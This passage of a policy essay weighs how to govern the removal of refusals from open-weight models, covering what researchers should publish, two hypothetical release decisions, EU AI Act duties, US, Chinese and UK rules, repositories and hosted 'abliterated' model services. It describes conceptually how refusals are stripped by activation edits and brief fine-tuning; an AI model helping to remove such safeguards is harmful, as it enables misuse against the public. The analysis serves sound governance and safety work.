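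If a model is highly capable and its refusals turn out to be removable, Hadley thinks it may be right to control its release or not release it at all. He still values open weights in general for their low cost, for privacy, and for letting countries without a frontier laboratory run capable systems under their own laws. Hosted access preserves few of these benefits, so it is a poor substitute for full release when a model poses little danger.

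### What a researcher should publish

Suppose a researcher finds an edit that removes a model's denials of inner states. They could publish an analysis of the results, the direction the edit uses, working code or an edited copy of the model. Someone with only the analysis would still have to do most of the work to reproduce the edit, while anyone who downloaded the edited model could use it immediately.

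The researcher should first check what else the edit changes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* recommends supplementing a count of refusals with a test for unusual claims, using prompts that invite the model to make things up. This test matters because an edit that makes a model agree with almost anything will also make it claim to have feelings. If the model still refuses harmful requests and makes no more false claims than it did before the edit, the researcher has little reason to withhold anything.

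If the edit weakens refusals, the paper advises separating "interpretability analyses from intervention artifacts", which presumably include steering vectors and edited models. The paper does not say which of these to withhold, and its researchers published all their experimental code.

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts a steering vector into permanent changes to selected parts of a model, using a formula and no further training. The method was designed to control models with less damage to their other abilities, and its applications include making models safer, but it does not depend on how the vector was made. A researcher who publishes a vector for use at run time should therefore assume that someone else could build it into a weight file and distribute the file.

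The researchers behind five relevant papers made different choices.

| Work | What the researchers made public | Their reasoning or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | Results and an outline of the method, but no retrained weights | Openness is worth the small help to attackers |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Results and all experimental code | Others can reproduce the work |
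| Yap | Steering vectors, code and the tools used to build the vectors | Others can reproduce the work and study how to detect steering |
| Jin and colleagues | A detailed procedure, tested on refusals to write adult fiction | Other methods already remove behaviours |
| Sun and colleagues | Code for converting vectors into weight edits | Better control of models |

Yap argues that misuse is limited because an attacker must already control the computer running the model. This requirement protects a hosting company's customers from one another, but anyone with suitable hardware can meet it by downloading an open-weight model. A better argument for publishing the vectors is that withholding them would have achieved little, since the computing for the whole study cost only about $250.

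Jin and colleagues argue that their work improves understanding of edits that were already possible. This argument is convincing for refusals but less so for watermarks and claims of identity, because they themselves say that the direction method offers no ready way to remove those.

Withholding a direction for a small open-weight model usually protects very little, because someone else can compute one for a few dollars. It may help more to withhold an easy-to-use tool or an edited copy of the model, because people with little technical skill could use either.

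Secrecy also hinders research. Fafuła's stock market study, for example, was harder to interpret because the maker of the edited models had not fully published the procedure. If an edit weakens refusals in a highly capable model, a reasonable compromise is to publish the analysis and the evaluation code, but share the direction and the editing code only with researchers who want to check the result.

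### Two hypothetical models

Two invented models show how the steps fit together. Suppose a test of dangerous biological ability is scored from 0 to 100, and the developers think a model that scores 60 or more would give a novice serious help. The best open-weight model already available scores 40 with its refusals removed.

| Step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate as trained | 95% | 95% |
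| Score without refusals, after extra training | 35 | 72 |
| Refusal rate after the removal test | 3% after a simple edit | 70% after a simple edit; 5% after brief fine-tuning |
| Comparison with the best available open model | 5 points lower | 32 points higher |
| Terms | Full release | Hosted access |

The developer of model A disregards the 95 per cent refusal rate, because the removal test reduced it to 3 per cent. The developer estimates that better tools and further training could add 10 points to the score after release, bringing it to 45, still well below 60. The release would add little to what people can already do, so the developer publishes the weights.

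The developer also publishes the base model, because withholding it would hinder researchers without stopping anyone else from making the simple edit. It also reports the result of the removal test, so that companies building products on the model know they can't rely on its refusals to protect against someone who edits it.

A researcher finds an edit that removes model A's denials and lowers its refusal rate from 95 to 20 per cent. Anyone can already reduce the rate to 3 per cent, so publishing the direction adds almost no risk. The researcher publishes the analysis, direction and code, and states prominently that the edit weakens refusals. Other researchers can make an edited copy to check the result, so the researcher does not need to publish one.

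Model B's defence withstands the simple edit fairly well, but brief fine-tuning defeats it. The developer therefore has to judge the model by its score of 72, which is above the threshold and far above anything already available. A delay would not change that score. On the assumptions above, sending the weights to 100 vetted institutions would carry a 63 per cent chance of a leak within a year. The developer instead offers hosted access and lets a small number of approved researchers edit the activations.

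One of those researchers finds a direction that can be used to edit out model B's denials and most of its refusals. Outsiders cannot use the direction while the weights remain on the developer's computers, but someone could steal the weights, or the developer could release them later, and the researcher could not then withdraw a published direction. The researcher therefore publishes the analysis without the direction and gives the direction to the host, so that other approved researchers can repeat the experiment there.

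The developer could also filter the relevant biology out of the training data and retrain the model. If the new version scored 45 even after serious attempts to restore the knowledge, the case for a full release would be much stronger. The developer would have to repeat the removal test and the comparison before deciding.

Now suppose that six months later a competitor releases an open-weight model that scores 74. Releasing the original model B would then add little by the marginal measure, but its score would still be above the threshold. The developer should keep it hosted for now, because releasing a second dangerous model would make it harder for hosting companies to limit access to the first. If limiting access proved impossible, the developer could release model B later.

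## What laws, hosts and inference providers can do after release

After a developer releases a model's weights, a repository stores the file, someone may alter it, an inference provider may run it for customers, and a user sends it requests. Laws and company rules apply at each of these points, but most of them depend on somebody distributing a model or selling access to one, so they don't cover a user who edits activations on their own machine.

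| Point in the chain | What the rules can do | What a purely runtime edit escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Require tests and safeguards before release | Any later correction, because the developer never sees the edit |
| Repository or code host | Remove or restrict files | Removal of altered models, because the only model file is the original |
| Modifier | Impose a provider's duties on some people who publish altered models | Those duties, because no altered model reaches the market |
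| Inference provider | Ban some products; require checks on customers | Both, if users run the model themselves |
| User | Punish harmful acts and illegal material | Very little, because these laws do not depend on how the user got the output |

### The developer's duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, roughly a model that can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a developer that uploads its model to another company's repository is the provider, and the repository is not. The upload places the model on the EU market even if the download is free, wherever the developer is based. Moonshot and Z.ai therefore have the same basic duties as the French developer Mistral when they offer models in the EU.

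The EU AI Act requires providers to document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act's open-source exemption removes the duties to document the model and appoint a representative, but providers must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

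To qualify, a developer must publish information about the model's architecture and use as well as its weights, and the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

The licence can still contain some safety terms. The Commission accepts checks on who downloads the model, as long as they don't unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. It also accepts proportionate limits on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on using the model to develop weapons would probably qualify, but a ban on removing its refusals is less likely to, because the Commission interprets the right to modify the model as unrestricted.

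The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which are roughly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) carries systemic risk, and the Commission can designate others. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

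A provider may argue that its model is less capable than the amount of computing suggests, but the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model off the list. This rule suits open-weight models because a very capable model remains very capable after someone removes its refusals.

The European Commission has enforced these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

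### What the Code of Practice asks about tampering

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. These examples don't include abliteration, but an appendix lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among the sources of systemic risk.

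The robustness the Code requires depends on how the developer releases the model, so refusals that are adequate behind an API may not be adequate when the weights can be downloaded. Developers must also leave a safety margin in case someone circumvents or deactivates a safeguard, and the Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. Since no published defence reliably withstands both editing and fine-tuning, a developer following the Code would find it hard to justify an open release by pointing to refusals. The developer would need evidence that the model is acceptable without them, such as the tests OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

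Developers have fewer duties under the Code after release, when they can do less. They should keep gathering information about the model, for instance by monitoring software repositories and public forums, and give independent evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the risk becomes unacceptable, they should restrict, withdraw or recall the model, although a recall cannot remove copies people have already downloaded. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them.

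Some of the main open-weight developers have not signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page lists Google, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories, and xAI as a signatory to the safety chapter only. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list, which the Commission updates as it confirms signatures. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign. Companies that have not signed still have the same legal duties, but must show compliance by other means.

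### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Commission considers someone who modifies another company's model to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

A rough calculation shows how far an edit falls below that line. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and running it takes about 2. Suppose that a model has N parameters and learned from D tokens, and that someone runs it over d tokens to find and test an edit. The edit's share of the original training compute is

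2Nd / 6ND = d / 3D

The number of parameters cancels out, so the share reaches one third only when d equals D, which means the person runs the model over as much text as the developer trained it on. If the developer trained on 15 trillion tokens and the edit uses 10 million, which is a high estimate, the share is about 0.00002 per cent, and the threshold is 1.5 million times higher. Even that share may be too high, because the Commission's test counts training compute and an edit involves no training.

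A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. Running a 70-billion-parameter model over 10 million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than 1/20,000 of the lower threshold.

Fine-tuning also usually stays far below the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore filtered knowledge by training on 305 million tokens, after the original training on 550 billion. This took about 0.06 per cent of the original compute, roughly one six-hundredth of the threshold. Earlier defences usually failed after far less fine-tuning.

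The European Commission expects the amount of computing used to modify a model to reflect how much the model has changed. This is reasonable when someone adds abilities by training on a lot of new data, but it works badly for removing a refusal, which takes almost no computing and can greatly change how people can misuse the model. A regulator could argue that such an edit significantly changes the model's systemic risk and that the compute test is only indicative. The Commission's FAQ makes that argument harder, because it says modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third compute threshold.

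The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so at present a person who publishes an abliterated model is very unlikely to count as its provider. The Commission could add a separate test for removed safeguards, and has left itself room to change its approach as the technology develops. Such a test would need a threshold based on the model's abilities, or it would put the same duties on a hobbyist who alters a small, old model as on someone who removes the safeguards from a leading one. It would still not cover a runtime edit that nobody distributes or sells.

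### The bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material

Two newer EU rules do not depend on computing power. An amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The bans cover supplying such a system as well as using it (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026). They took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

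A provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to produce this material. It also breaks the rule if the system's design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" technical measures to prevent it. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples.

The rule clearly applies to a company that removes an image model's refusals and sells it as a way to undress people in photographs. It is less clear what the rule means for the developer of a general image model that anyone can download and edit. If removing the model's refusals takes minutes, a regulator might decide that refusals alone are not an adequate safeguard. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid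 gender violence pushback* (2026), is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

The bans cover only a small part of what a model can do once its refusals are removed. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, an edited model produced a nude portrait of a fictional adult, which the ban would not cover because it showed no identifiable person. Neither ban covers a chat model's written advice on explosives.

Users break the rule only if they use a system for the specific purpose of making the banned material. The Act's definition of a "deployer", its term for a user, also leaves out people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so criminal law has to cover someone who edits an image model at home. MLex's *EU lawmakers broaden definition of child sexual abuse crimes* reports a provisional agreement to extend the EU's criminal offences to AI-generated abuse material. Such an offence also covers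 material made with a model edited at run time, because it concerns the material, not the model.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. On the first day, the Commission also used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps, The Brussels Times reports. None of these services is a model repository. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. The ban alone had not taken them offline, but the report appeared only a day after it began, too early to show that enforcement will fail.

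### The United States, China and the UK

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government not restrict open weights for now, but monitor the risks and be ready to act. Tools for removing refusals have become much easier to use since then.

In late April 2026 NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium, demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. WXXI News quotes one of them, Republican Andy Ogles, who found it "frightening" how readily available such software was. Such a demonstration does not measure the marginal risk of these models.

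The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed federal agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, develop classified tests of cyber ability, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". An open-weight developer that takes part could learn about a dangerous ability while it can still withhold the weights. But the review does nothing about copies that people alter after release, and the cyber tests do not measure how easily someone can remove a model's refusals.

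California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers open weights. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it counts making a model available for others to modify or copy as deployment. The developer must publish a report when it releases such a model, and large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. A person who edits someone else's model does not become a "frontier developer" under this law, because a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, that much computing to train the model. New York's RAISE Act also puts its duties on large developers.

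China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) regulate services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. They would cover a public chatbot built on an altered model, but not a laboratory that edits a model for its own research.

The UK has no law specifically for open weights, and its main contribution so far has been AISI's testing and research. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compared the EU, the US, China and the UK and found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. It recommends basing the degree of openness on a rigorous risk assessment.

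### Repositories and code hosts

Repositories mostly act under their own rules. WXXI News, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, reports that platforms such as Hugging Face can limit access to models trained specifically for "harmful purposes". That description fits a model trained to write fraudulent emails better than it fits a general chat model with its refusals removed. Thousands of abliterated models remain listed on Hugging Face.

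Code hosts have a similar problem with tools that remove refusals. GitHub told the Financial Times that it prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns. According to The Irish Times, it allows source code that people could use to develop malware, because such code has educational value and benefits the security community. A refusal-removal tool is at least one step further from an attack than malware code, so it would be odd for GitHub to ban it while allowing that code.

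People who run a model repository need to be able to identify the models it stores before they can apply stricter rules. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes methods for tracing which model another was derived from and for hiding a watermark in the weights. People can get round these methods with some effort, but AISI thinks they could still be useful, much as fingerprints are in criminal investigations. It expects the main obstacle to be getting distribution platforms to adopt them.

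Tracing shows only where a file came from, and most altered versions of a model have a harmless purpose, so a repository would also need to test whether an altered copy still refuses harmful requests. It could then label the file with the result, or restrict downloads of the most capable models that fail the test and leave small, old ones alone. A label could also warn users about side effects. None of this affects runtime edits, because the user downloads the original file.

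### Hosted services and checks on their customers

Companies that sell access to models stripped of safety behaviours are easier to find than people who run them privately. Abliteration, whose hosted service launched a stripped version of GLM-5.3, is based in Palo Alto, California, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. American authorities could therefore enforce a rule against it, even though the original model is Chinese.

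The company has chosen fairly light controls. Its moderation layer is optional, and SC Media reports that it is working on preventing violence. Fame Systems reports that it has a few hard limits but requires no standard identity check. For regular access, it keeps operational metadata but not prompts or responses. This protects a security firm's confidential work but may leave investigators with little evidence if a customer misuses the service.

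Under the EU guidelines, removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 would probably not make such a company the provider of a general-purpose model. It could still be the provider of the AI system it sells, and the bans on intimate images and child sexual abuse material apply to systems. However, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company builds the model into a product sold there, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider, regardless of how much computing it used.

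Hadley wants duties to apply along the model's supply chain. He proposes that inference providers carry out proportionate checks on customers who run stripped models at scale. Abliteration argues that identity checks are bad at telling legitimate users from abusive ones, and warns against access barriers that would shut out smaller providers.

The company has a point that harmful users are hard to tell from legitimate ones. Suppose that a service has 10,000 customers, ten of whom intend serious harm, and that a check flags eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Of the roughly 508 people flagged, only 8, or 1.6 per cent, intend serious harm. A provider that refused everyone it flagged would turn away about 500 legitimate customers to stop eight harmful ones.

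Identity checks may also make customers less willing to ask for help with a crime, and they let the police trace those who do. This works only if the provider also keeps some record of use. A reasonable rule could require both identity checks and usage records for the most capable stripped models, with a short limit on how long the provider keeps the records and strict conditions for reading them.

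Checking heavy users might catch mass fraud and automated hacking, which take many requests. But someone who wants one set of instructions for a weapon may need only a few dozen answers and would stay below any sensible usage threshold. Checks for weapons risks should therefore depend on what the model can do, however little the customer uses it.

A duty to check customers makes sense for companies that sell access to stripped models, because they know what they are selling. Companies that rent out computers may not know what their customers run, so a duty to act on credible reports of abuse is more realistic for them. They could compare customers' model files with known altered ones, but a customer who edits the model at run time would have the original file and pass. To find the edit, the company would have to inspect the customer's program or read the model's answers, which would be a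 large intrusion on everyone who uses the service lawfully.

Customer checks are most useful for models too large for most people to run themselves. If a model stripped of its safety behaviours can run on a laptop, a customer who fails the check can download it and run it there.

### Objections to restriction

Weidmann objects that restrictions would leave unrestricted models available only to the powerful. This objection is weaker against customer checks at a hosted service, because everyone remains free to run a model themselves. It is stronger against rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and against letting a few repositories decide privately which models people can have. Governments can partly answer it by exempting small models and letting people appeal when a repository removes their work.

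Most of the rules discussed here cover public distribution and hosted services, so they don't apply to people who run a model on their own computers. A hospital or a law firm may do this to keep its documents private, and a government may do it to avoid depending on a foreign company. The rules also don't apply to anyone who misuses a model privately, and changing that would mean monitoring what people do on their own computers. Such monitoring seems too intrusive to justify when there is so little evidence of misuse by people running models with their safety behaviours removed.

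Restrictions could also hinder defensive research. Abliteration's co-founder told TechCrunch that the company wants to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert whom SC Media also cites, likens abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Both may be right, since the same service can have both defenders and attackers as customers. Identity checks would be a small burden for an established security firm, but an independent researcher without an employer to vouch for them could lose access. Rules on altered files pose less of a risk to researchers who study trained denials, because they can download the original weights and edit the activations as the model runs.

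The last objection is that restrictions only move the problem elsewhere. Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool available if platforms such as Hugging Face take down abliterated models. A service that leaves California for a more permissive country could keep its customers, and a determined person will probably find another copy of a model that has been taken down.

Removing files from the best-known repositories may deter less determined people. In the earlier made-up example, the number of harmful requests answered fell sharply when fewer users could obtain the edit. Removal could have this kind of effect, but nobody has measured how large it would be. Removal would do little against a skilled attacker, who can make the edit without help.
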